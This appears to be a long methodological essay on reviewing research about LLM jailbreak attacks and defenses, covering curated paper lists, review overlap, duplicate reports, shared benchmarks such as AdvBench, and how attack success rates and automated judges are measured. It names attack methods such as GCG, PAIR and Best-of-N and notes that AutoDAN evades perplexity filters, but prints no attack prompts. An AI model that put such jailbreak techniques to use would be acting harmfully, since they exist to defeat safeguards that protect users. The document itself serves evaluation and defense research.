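Awesome-LM-SSP, one of the larger lists, covers the safety, security and privacy of large models. The copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, contains 2,352 papers, 530 of them in the jailbreak category. Five named organizers run the list and collect papers by hand. Others can suggest a paper by filling in a short table with its title, link, code, venue, category, model type and a comment.

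In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 351 changes to the list by eight people. Its score for how evenly contributors share the work implies that one person made about 41% of the changes.

Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs is a more specialized list kept by the GitHub user yueliu1999. According to the copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, it collects "state-of-the-art, novel, exciting jailbreak methods", and its tables give each paper's date, title and venue, with links to the paper and any code. In February 2025 it had roughly 140 links under attacks and 70 under defenses. *Awesome Jailbreak Guardrails* is narrower still and lists defenses by title and venue.

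None of these lists has a column for results, so readers can't tell from the lists whether a defense worked or whether anyone later broke it. The organizers of Awesome-LM-SSP ask for corrections, but the example they give is a preprint that a conference has since accepted. A curator could note in the comment column that a defense failed a re-test, although the suggested labels there are terms such as "benchmark", "agent" and "defense". The entry for a perplexity filter can therefore stay the same after attackers have learned to beat the filter. Peng and colleagues report that AutoDAN beats such filters by generating prompts that read like ordinary language.

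These lists may be biased, but this is difficult to prove. The table separates the available evidence from what people might infer from it.

| Suspected bias | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A few people's interests shape the list | Eight people made all 351 changes to Awesome-LM-SSP | Whether other curators would choose differently |
| Curators favor accepted papers | Awesome-LM-SSP took in 108 papers from one conference, ICLR 2024, in a single batch | Whether it misses more preprints than conference papers |
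| Curators favor attacks | Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs links to about twice as many attacks as defenses | Whether researchers also publish twice as many attacks |
| Curators favor striking results | Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs says it wants "exciting" methods | Whether it leaves out failures |
| Lists copy one another | Awesome-LM-SSP credits several earlier lists as inspiration | How many entries it took from them |

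The ICLR figure of 108 papers comes from a June 2024 copy of *Awesome LM SSP*, which listed 831 papers, 167 of them on jailbreaks. The 108 papers cover all the topics in the list, not just jailbreaks.

A team could test whether curated lists favor striking results by drawing a random sample of defense papers from arXiv, recording each paper's findings, and checking which papers the lists include. Until someone does this, the claim that curated lists exaggerate how well defenses work is plausible but unproven.

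Some curators explain their methods. *Awesome Large Model Safety*, a list connected to a survey, describes how its compilers removed papers that were not technical or not about safety, which left 390. Even a list with no stated method can show what a database search missed. Of nine consecutive entries in *Awesome Jailbreak Guardrails*, from a guard called R²-Guard to a defense called Rapid Response, only R²-Guard and a filter called HSF appear in the reference list of Barcha Correia and colleagues.

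Of the seven missing entries, four are arXiv preprints, two are conference papers, and one is Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier for which the list cites a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some of the seven might have failed the review's criteria or come out too late, and nine entries are a very small sample. Still, this check takes only a few minutes, and it suggests that the review missed a good many guard classifiers. It also suggests that reviewers should search the pages where companies release their models, since some guards may have no ordinary paper.

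### Measuring overlap between reviews

Suppose three surveys all conclude that guard classifiers work. If they cover the same studies, a reader has one body of evidence summarized three times. If they cover almost entirely different studies, each survey must have missed most of what the others found. Medical researchers measure this overlap with the corrected covered area:

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N - r}{rc - r}$$

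Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different studies in them, and N is the total number of inclusions, so a study that appears in three reviews adds three to N. The numerator is the number of repeat appearances, and the denominator is what that number would be if every review included every study. The result is 0% when the reviews share no studies and 100% when they all include the same studies.

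Imagine three reviews with 30, 40 and 50 studies, or 120 inclusions in all, and suppose that they cover 90 different studies:

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{120 - 90}{90 \times 3 - 90} = \frac{30}{180} \approx 16.7\%$$

A common rule of thumb in medicine treats anything above 15% as very high overlap, even though most of the studies may appear in only one review. If no study appears in all three reviews, these numbers mean that 30 studies appear in two reviews and 60 in only one. The shared studies are a reason to hesitate before counting the three reviews as independent support for a conclusion. But if the reviews all set out to answer the same question, it is also worrying that two thirds of the studies turned up in only one.

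A difference in size between two reviews also limits how high their corrected covered area can be. Barcha Correia and colleagues mention two earlier surveys that each cover around 20 studies of defenses. Even if their own review of 88 studies included all 20 from one of those surveys, the corrected covered area for the pair would be only about 23% (20/88). Anyone who reports the measure should therefore also give the size of each review, and preferably publish the grid showing which review included which study.

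### Estimating how many studies every search missed

The corrected covered area describes only the studies that somebody found. To estimate how many studies everyone missed, reviewers can use ecologists' method for counting fish. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

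With two searches in place of two catches, let n₁ be the number of relevant studies in one search, n₂ the number in the other, and m the number in both. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's studies that the first one also found, m/n₂, should be close to the share of *all* studies that the first one found, n₁/T, where T is the unknown total. Rearranging gives the capture–recapture estimate:

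$$T \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a database search finds 200 defense studies, a curated list has 150, and 60 appear in both. The estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. Together the two sources contain 290 different studies, so about 210 are still missing.

Now suppose the curator also added 60 papers to the list by copying them from the database results. The list grows to 210 papers and the overlap to 120, which changes the estimate to 200 × 210 / 120 = 350. The two sources still contain the same 290 studies, but the estimated number of missing studies falls from 210 to 60, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

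This is a serious problem for jailbreak research. Awesome-LM-SSP acknowledges earlier lists, and Hong and colleagues used earlier surveys and curated bibliographies to build their collection, so comparing their 272 papers with a popular list could be falsely reassuring. Fame has a similar effect even when curators don't copy from each other, because most will find Llama Guard on their own and most may miss the same obscure workshop paper.

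The estimate can also be much too high when two sources cover different kinds of papers. Scopus concentrates on peer-reviewed work, while NIST's references include preprints, so a study in one source was less likely to be in the other. Barcha Correia and colleagues don't report how many eligible studies came from both, but the number must be small if nearly 70 of the 88 are missing from NIST's report. If only one of the 52 Scopus studies was also in NIST's report, NIST had 20 eligible studies and the estimated total is 52 × 20 / 1 = 1,040. If three were in both, the estimate is 52 × 22 / 3, or about 381. Two more shared papers lower the estimate by more than 600, so neither estimate is reliable.

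A random sample avoids most of these problems. The team could draw 1,000 papers at random from arXiv's relevant categories and screen them all by hand. If 20 are eligible and the keyword search had already found 15 of them, the search's sensitivity on arXiv is about 75%. If the search found 90 eligible arXiv papers in total, arXiv probably has around 120. The margin of error is wide with only 20 eligible papers in the sample, and the estimate doesn't cover studies that never reached arXiv. The team could also use the five missed papers to find words to add to its search string.

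## Removing duplicates and finding studies that share data

A team that searches Scopus, arXiv and a few curated lists will find many papers more than once. It has to remove the duplicates before combining results, because a study that enters an analysis twice gets twice the weight it should.

### Records, reports and studies

Medical reviewers distinguish between records, reports and studies. A record is an entry in a database, with a title, authors and usually an abstract. A report is the document it describes, such as a journal article, a preprint or a thesis. A study is the research itself, which in medicine is usually a trial. One study can have several reports, and each report can have records in several databases. Cochrane requires reviewers to organize their lists of included and excluded papers by study, not by record.

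If two records describe the same article, the team can delete one. But when a study has several reports, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) tell reviewers in *Collecting data* to link them and keep them all, because a secondary report may give details of the methods that the main one leaves out.

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured how much double-counting can distort a meta-analysis. They found that 14 of 84 published reports of trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery, repeated data from nine trials. None of the 14 clearly cross-referenced the original, and four pairs of matching reports had no author in common. For the most duplicated comparison, they calculated how many patients doctors must treat to prevent vomiting in one patient. A lower number means a better drug.

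| Reports included | Number of reports | Patients treated per patient helped |
|---|---|---|
| Trials published once | 16 | 9.5 |
| Trials published repeatedly, originals only | 3 | 3.9 |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 |
| All originals and their duplicates | 25 | 4.9 |

Tramèr and colleagues call the change from 6.4 to 4.9 a 23% overestimate. The share of patients helped rises from about 16% to 20%, an increase of nearly a third. The duplicates had this effect because researchers republished the trials with the best results. If they had republished trials at random, the combined result would have been about right on average but would still have looked more precise than it was.

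The same thing could easily happen with jailbreak defenses. A paper with impressive results is more likely to move from preprint to workshop to conference, and each stage adds another report of the same study.

### A procedure for matching papers

A team can do most of the matching with a short program, but it needs people for the last two steps:

1. **Match identifiers.** Remove the version number from each arXiv identifier, so that the first and fourth versions of a preprint match. Then compare DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles. arXiv issues its own DOIs, so a preprint and its journal version usually have different ones.
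2. **Match titles and authors.** Convert both to lower case, remove accents and punctuation, and compare the full title and the first author's surname. Ignore the year, which often changes between versions.
3. **Check near matches by hand.** Open both papers whenever the titles are similar or the same people wrote about a defense with the same name.
4. **Group the reports into studies.** Record which reports belong together and why.

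The program should compare whole titles. If it ignored everything after the colon, it would merge every review whose title begins with "SoK".

Title matching also fails when authors rename a paper between the preprint and the conference, or reuse their work in a longer document. For example, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) presents a public benchmark of the same name, built around 100 harmful requests. Alexander Robey, a co-author, repeated its description of those requests almost word for word in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and a program that compares titles would not connect the two.

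To judge whether two papers describe the same study, Li and colleagues suggest comparing registration numbers, sponsors, doses, numbers of participants and baseline data. Jailbreak studies rarely have registration numbers, but the address of the code repository can serve the same purpose. The closest equivalent to baseline data is the attack success rate without the defense. If two papers report the same rates to the decimal place for several undefended models, they probably describe the same experiment.

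### SmoothLLM from preprint to journal

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed *SmoothLLM*, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses. It relies on the fact that machine-generated attack strings often stop working after small changes. They posted the paper on arXiv on October 5, 2023, replaced it twice by the end of November, and posted a fourth version in June 2024. The paper is also listed on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and appeared in a journal in 2025. The study therefore has six reports, counting each arXiv version separately.

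*SmoothLLM* kept its title between the NeurIPS and journal versions, but its claims changed. The abstract of the NeurIPS version reported that the defense cut ASR on many popular models to "below one percentage point". In the journal version, Robey and colleagues (2025) claimed only "improved robustness" against four named attacks and acknowledged a small but "non-negligible" drop in ordinary performance.

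The original result still seems to hold. Barcha Correia and colleagues list SmoothLLM under 2024 with the same four attacks, so they probably used the June 2024 version or one close to it. They report that it cuts the GCG attack's success rate from 51% to 0.1% on Llama 2 and from 5.6% to 0.8% on GPT-4. Both reduced rates are still below 1%, so the softer wording probably reflects the wider range of attacks. A reviewer who used only the 2023 abstract would have recorded a much broader claim than the researchers later made.

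Chao and colleagues also implemented SmoothLLM as one of the defenses in JailbreakBench. Their tests used a different set of requests, so a reviewer should treat them as a separate study. But all four of SmoothLLM's authors also worked on JailbreakBench, so the tests were not an independent check of the defense.

### Which version to use

Tramèr and colleagues treated the fullest or earliest report of each trial as the original. For machine learning papers, the latest full version is usually a better choice because researchers often add attacks and correct mistakes after the first preprint. The protocol could require the team to use the latest full version available on the search date, record its version number, and check earlier versions for changes.

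If the numbers have changed, what the team should do depends on the reason.

| Reason for the change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The researchers corrected an error | Use the corrected number |
| They added models or attacks | Add the new results to the same study |
| They changed the judge or other settings | Use the result that best fits the protocol and record the other |
| The target model itself changed | Keep both numbers, with the dates of the tests |
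| They gave no explanation | Ask them, and run the analysis with each number |

Target models change over time. When Chao and colleagues tested GCG on GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 44% to 50% of requests, depending on the source of the requests. After they released their attack prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which they attribute to likely safety patches. Both results can be correct for the dates of the tests.

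Reports of one study can also describe its methods differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examines how attack success rate depends on the judge and the number of attempts. It notes that an earlier thesis and a slide about the work left out a step in the formula for scoring responses. A reviewer who found only the thesis would have copied the wrong formula. Whatever the reason for a discrepancy, the review team should not average the versions or choose the one with the larger effect.

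### AdvBench and the papers that share it

Two papers can have different authors, defenses and experiments and still overlap because they use the same harmful requests. The most common source of shared requests is AdvBench, a set of 520 published in 2023 in the same paper as the GCG attack. Barcha Correia and colleagues found that 25 of their 88 studies, about 28%, used this attack and request set as a benchmark. Their catalog labels 23 of the 25 "GCG/AdvBench" and the other two just "AdvBench", so readers can't always tell whether a paper used the attack, the requests or both. Five of the 25 studies are about input or output filters, which include guard classifiers.

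There are also duplicates within AdvBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored the similarity of each pair of requests and counted a request as duplicated if its score with at least one other request reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, more than 11% of the requests were almost exact copies. At 0.95, more than 45% (at least 234 requests) were duplicated.

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of math problems. This comparison is less convincing because AdvBench consists of short instructions to produce something harmful, and many would score as similar even if the harmful content requested was different. The near-exact copies are a clearer problem because a model that refuses one request will usually refuse its copy too, so the second test adds little information while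 giving that topic extra weight.

The 2023 PAIR paper used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests chosen to exclude duplicates and near-duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues still used it in 2026. With only 50 requests, each one changes the ASR by two percentage points, and an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The subset also doesn't reduce the overlap between papers. If anything, it makes the overlap more complete, because everyone who uses it tests the same 50 requests.

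Newer request sets are only partly independent of AdvBench. Chao and colleagues made sure all 100 requests in JailbreakBench were distinct, but they took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. They also compared judges on 200 jailbreak prompts they created from AdvBench requests.

Chao and colleagues tried four attacks on four undefended models. The AdvBench requests had a higher ASR than the newly written ones in ten of the 16 combinations, a lower one in two, and the same one in four. With only 18 AdvBench requests, many of the individual gaps could be chance, and Chao and colleagues suggest that a different mix of topics explains the pattern. Either way, papers that all use AdvBench may report rates that are all too high or all too low for the same reason.

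### What 20 papers on one request set are worth

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. Relatives tend to give similar answers, so 20 people from one family are less informative than 20 people chosen from across the country. The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance of an average:

$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

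For a jailbreak review, m is the number of papers that use the same request set, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two such papers. If ρ is 0, sharing requests makes no difference, and if ρ is 1, every paper gives the same result and all but one are redundant. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective number of independent studies.

Suppose 20 papers test guard classifiers on AdvBench and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the papers are worth 20 / 6.7, or about three independent studies. Other values of ρ give these results:

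| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 removes almost half of the apparent evidence. Extra papers on the same requests help very little. At a ρ of 0.3, going from 20 papers to 100 raises the effective number only from 3.0 to 3.3, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.33. A single paper on a completely new request set would add more than those 80 additional papers.

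Ignoring this correlation can make a combined result look much more precise than it is. Suppose the 20 papers find an average relative reduction of 60%, and results from papers on different request sets typically have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the reviewer treats the 20 papers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. With a ρ of 0.3, it runs from about 43% to 77%. The reviewer can't detect this extra uncertainty from the 20 papers alone, because a quirk of AdvBench would push all of their results in the same direction, and they could agree closely even if they were all wrong.

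The value of ρ is unknown. To estimate it, a team would need results from several request sets, each used in several papers. Until then, the team can report its conclusions for a range of values, such as 0.05 to 0.5. The value is probably lower for relative reductions than for raw ASRs, since an unusually easy set of requests raises the success rate both with and without the defense. It is also unlikely to be close to 1, because papers that share requests still differ in other ways. In the catalog by Barcha Correia and colleagues, GCG's success rate against undefended Llama 2 is 51% in the SmoothLLM paper and 71% in a paper about a fine-tuning method. They attribute such gaps to differences in the chosen subset of requests, the model variant and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

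The same formula applies to near-copies within a request set. If 520 requests came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group, the design effect would be 3.4 and the set would carry about as much information as 153 independent requests. Papers can also share a target model or a judge, and these clusters overlap, so they need the more flexible models that reviewers use to combine results.

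### Comparing defenses on the same requests

Using the same requests helps when researchers compare defenses within one experiment. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested defenses on the 100 JailbreakBench requests and gave each type of attack a fixed number of queries. Because every defense faced the same requests, easier requests cannot explain why one did better than another.

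This kind of paired comparison is also more precise. Imagine that a team tests two guards on the same 100 requests:

| | Guard B blocks | Guard B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A blocks** | 58 | 2 |
| **Guard A fails** | 12 | 28 |

Guard A fails on 40 of the same 100 requests and Guard B on 30, a difference of ten percentage points. If the team had tested each guard on a separate sample of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 points, so the guards might be equally good. Because both guards were tested on the same requests, the team can focus on the 14 where their results differ. Guard B does better on 12 of them, and the interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points.

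The comparison still applies only to requests like those in the test. If Guard B's developers tuned it on AdvBench, it could beat Guard A there and lose on requests that neither guard had seen. Twenty paired comparisons on AdvBench would all have this weakness, so the design effect still matters when a reviewer combines them.

Reviewers also need the result for each request to make a table like the one above. From the 40% and 30% failure rates alone, a reader can't tell whether the guards disagreed on ten requests or on 70. Chao and colleagues publish the prompt, the response and the judge's verdict for every request in the attacks they archive. If more researchers did the same, reviewers could make paired comparisons between defenses from different papers, as long as the papers used the same model, settings, attack and judge.

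## What a reported attack success rate measures

Two papers can test the same defense on the same model and requests and still report attack success rates that aren't comparable. One team may try each request once and the other 50 times. One judge may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while the other counts only replies that give usable help.

### Estimates and estimands

An ASR comes from one experiment, but readers usually want to know a broader quantity, such as how often a certain kind of attack would succeed against a defended chatbot. Statisticians call the broader quantity the estimand and the reported number an estimate of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to jailbreaks in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Their estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, given a population of harmful requests, a definition of success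 and the conditions of the attack. They argue that two ASRs are worth comparing if their estimands match and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

They explain the matching condition with a medical analogy, in which a trial reports how many patients on a new drug survive for two years and how many on the standard treatment survive for three. More people survive two years than three, so the new drug could look better even if it did nothing. Enrolling more patients would make both survival rates more precise, but the rates would still cover different lengths of time.

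Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited jailbreak paper compared two attacks after giving them different numbers of attempts. The paper reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. For GCG, the researchers judged one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged that. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 89% is close to an estimate of how often at least one of 392 does. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these figures. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts per request as well.

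### Average, any-of-N and any-variant rates

Suppose researchers send each of n requests N times, and let S_ik be 1 if try k at request i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The basic attack success rate (ASR) is the average of S_ik over all n × N tries.

The any-of-N rate is the share of requests for which at least one try succeeds:

$$\text{Any-of-}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k \le N}\ S_{ik}$$

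Most attacks also have settings, such as a choice of template or a number of rounds. If S_iv is the result for request i under variant v of an attack, the any-variant rate is the share of requests that at least one variant gets through:

$$\text{Any-variant} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{v}\ S_{iv}$$

Many papers instead report the single variant that did best overall:

$$\text{Best variant} = \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{iv}$$

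The last two formulas look alike, but they can give quite different answers. Imagine that a team tries three variants of an attack on four requests:

| Request | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | Failure |
| 2 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 3 | Failure | Failure | Success |
| 4 | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Four of the 12 tries succeed, so the average rate is 33%. Variant A succeeds most often, at 50%. At least one variant succeeds on every request except request 4, so the any-variant rate is 75%. A paper could call any of these figures "the ASR".

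A reviewer can't tell from a metric's name which rate a paper reports. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use "Top-1" for a version of the any-variant rate, while others use it for the best variant. They also found that many papers define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A reviewer may therefore have to email the researchers to find out how they calculated a reported percentage.

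The best-variant rate has another problem if researchers choose the best variant using the same requests on which they report its success rate. That variant will have done well partly by luck, so its success rate will usually be lower on new requests.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of how much an attack depends on its settings. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best variant with the mean of all the variants:

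$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Their other measure, Union Coverage, is the any-variant rate. They tested both on 100 HarmBench requests:

| Attack and model | Variants | Mean ASR | Best ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 0.425 | 88% |
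| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 0.842 | 43% |

For bijection learning on Mistral, the best variant's success rate is about five times the mean, but it fails on 19 requests that other variants succeed on. Testing a defense against only that variant would not show how well the others work against it.

Both measures depend on which variants the researchers choose to include. Adding a few useless variants lowers the mean and raises the VSM, and adding any variant can raise Union Coverage but never lower it. A longer list also gives the attack more tries. Maple and colleagues ran one search per variant, so they can't say how far PAIR's coverage would have risen above 69% if they had repeated the best variant instead. The measures are still useful for judging a defense if researchers run the same list of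 variants with the defense on and off, since the defense may change which variant works best.

### How repeated attempts change the result

If each try at a request has the same probability p of success, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of K tries succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 400. The chance rises only because the attacker tries the same attack more often.

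The effect on the apparent strength of a defense can be dramatic. Suppose a defense cuts the success probability of a single try from 10% to 1% for every request:

| Tries per request | ASR without defense | ASR with defense | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 90 | Almost 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

All four rows describe the same defense. It would work very well against an attacker who gives up after one refusal, but would be nearly useless against one who can run a script for a few hours. A review that pooled a one-try study with a 90-try study would find a large disagreement where none exists.

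The formula can't reliably convert every study to the same number of tries without the results for each request. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of single tries. If every request to the first model has a 10% chance of success, 20 tries raise the ASR to 88%. If a tenth of the requests to the second model always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR stays at 10% however many tries the attacker makes. The formula also fails for attacks that adapt after each refusal, because their later tries are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones.

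An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows the size of the error. A method they label DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests to the model Vicuna-7B with one response per request. If every request had a 32% chance of success per try, five responses per request would have raised the rate to about 85%. The actual rate was 66%, as one would expect if some requests are much easier than others, though with only 50 requests, chance could have shifted these rates considerably.

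The same experiment reversed a ranking. A method labeled Rewriting had originally beaten DeepInception by 64% to 32%, but it had run five separate searches and could use up to 25 responses per request. When Nguyen and colleagues cut Rewriting to one search with up to five responses and allowed DeepInception five responses, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Because they changed the number of searches and the number of responses together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

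An attack that gets many tries should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, the strictest judge counted 50% of requests as successes, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different set of requests and repeated them unaltered to the same model 50 times, at a setting that makes answers highly random. They got an ASR of 83%, while the best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had a reported ASR of 88% on that model. The judges were different, so the five-point gap means little, but the high baseline makes it unclear how much the jailbreak added.

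The randomness of the model's answers matters for the same reason. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% across most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. At the more random settings, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, which barely changes the average but adds up over 49 tries. A defense paper that uses the least random setting may therefore report a low ASR that doesn't apply to a chatbot running on its normal settings.

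### What counts as a success

So far, the examples have mostly taken the judge's verdict for granted. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models, with the same 50 requests each time, and applied three judges. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is Qwen3, a general language model that follows written criteria from a benchmark called StrongREJECT and scores whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The table gives the successes out of 150 for three of the methods:

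| Method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| DeepInception | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| PAP | 93 | 10 | 79 |

The low-resource languages method scores highest of the eight under keyword matching and lowest under Qwen3. The team read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this method and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

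The study doesn't establish that Qwen3 is right and the other judges are too lenient, because the trained classifier is harsher than Qwen3 on the other two methods and nobody checked Qwen3's verdicts in this study against a proper set of human labels. Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for PAP, the method to which it gave its highest average score. This may be a coincidence, but it isn't ideal for a model to judge attacks that use prompts it wrote.

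Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of models by ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36%, respectively, with a judge based on ChatGPT.

Some of these disagreements come from different definitions rather than mistakes. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published ASRs, which they attribute partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Depending on the paper, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't explicitly refuse, if it makes a real attempt to answer, or if its answer achieves the harmful aim. Two judges can apply different definitions perfectly and still disagree, so reviewers need to know which definition a judge uses before they can say whether it is accurate.

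ASR can also mislead when the test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which models had complied with 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven of the others borderline and two plainly acceptable. A defense can therefore lower its ASR on this test by refusing harmless requests.

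### The "Coin Flip" audit

Researchers can measure how often judges are wrong by having people rate the same responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal, is a large audit of this kind. The team took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models. People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labelers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labelers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

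They then compared four automatic judges with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 responses. Half of the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges did little better, and their accuracy depended on both the model and the attack. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

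A judge can also do badly because its cutoff is in the wrong place. To rule this out, the team calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the judge JailJudge scored Llama's answers, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the cutoff would not have fixed the problem.

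These figures are alarming, but they don't describe how accurate the judges are on ordinary test results. The team first screened the responses with another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, and people labeled only those it flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of work, since most attacks fail and most failures are obvious refusals, but it also left the judges with unusually hard cases.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90 of those along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The judge is right about 90% of all the responses. But if people label only the 180 it flagged, half will turn out to be harmless, and its accuracy on that set will be 50%. Any other judge that makes the same errors will also score 50% on that set. The four judges do seem to share errors. On responses that all the other judges had gotten wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy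 fell as low as 17%.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on less selective data and got much better results. On 400 labeled responses that included refusals, a judge called JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5%, and the same HarmBench judge that did so poorly in the audit 88.3%. JADES's agreement was also high, at 95.2%, on a separate set of 330 responses without refusals.

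High accuracy can still be misleading. Only 73 of those 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every response a failure would score 78%. A judge from JailbreakBench scored 85.5% on the same set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Each set also came from a team that developed one of the judges, JADES or JailMeter, and may reflect that team's idea of success.

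The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the made-up example, a judge that is 90% accurate produces an ASR of 18% when the true rate is 10%. The audit's title exaggerates how bad judges are in general, but its warning about inflated success rates is well founded.

That warning is especially relevant to attacks with many tries, because each response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success for 39.5% of requests after 50 tries. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, makes up to 10,000 tries. With that many, even a judge that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 failed responses would report a false success for about 63% of requests.

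The audit team corrected for false alarms by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction is rough because when several responses to a request are flagged, only one has to be harmful for the attack to have worked. With a precision of 30% and five flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful would be 83% if the errors were independent, not 30%. The audit team makes a similar point and recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request.

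The correction also leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed. Let q be the reported ASR and m the share of supposed failures that were actually successes. For a rate based on single responses, the full correction is:

$$\text{True rate} = q \times \text{precision} + (1 - q) \times m$$

The audit can show only how many of the reported successes were real, because nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT had rated safe. With a reported ASR of 20% and a precision of 60%, the confirmed successes make up 12% of all attempts. If 5% of the responses rated safe were also successes, they would add 4 percentage points, and the true rate would be 16%.

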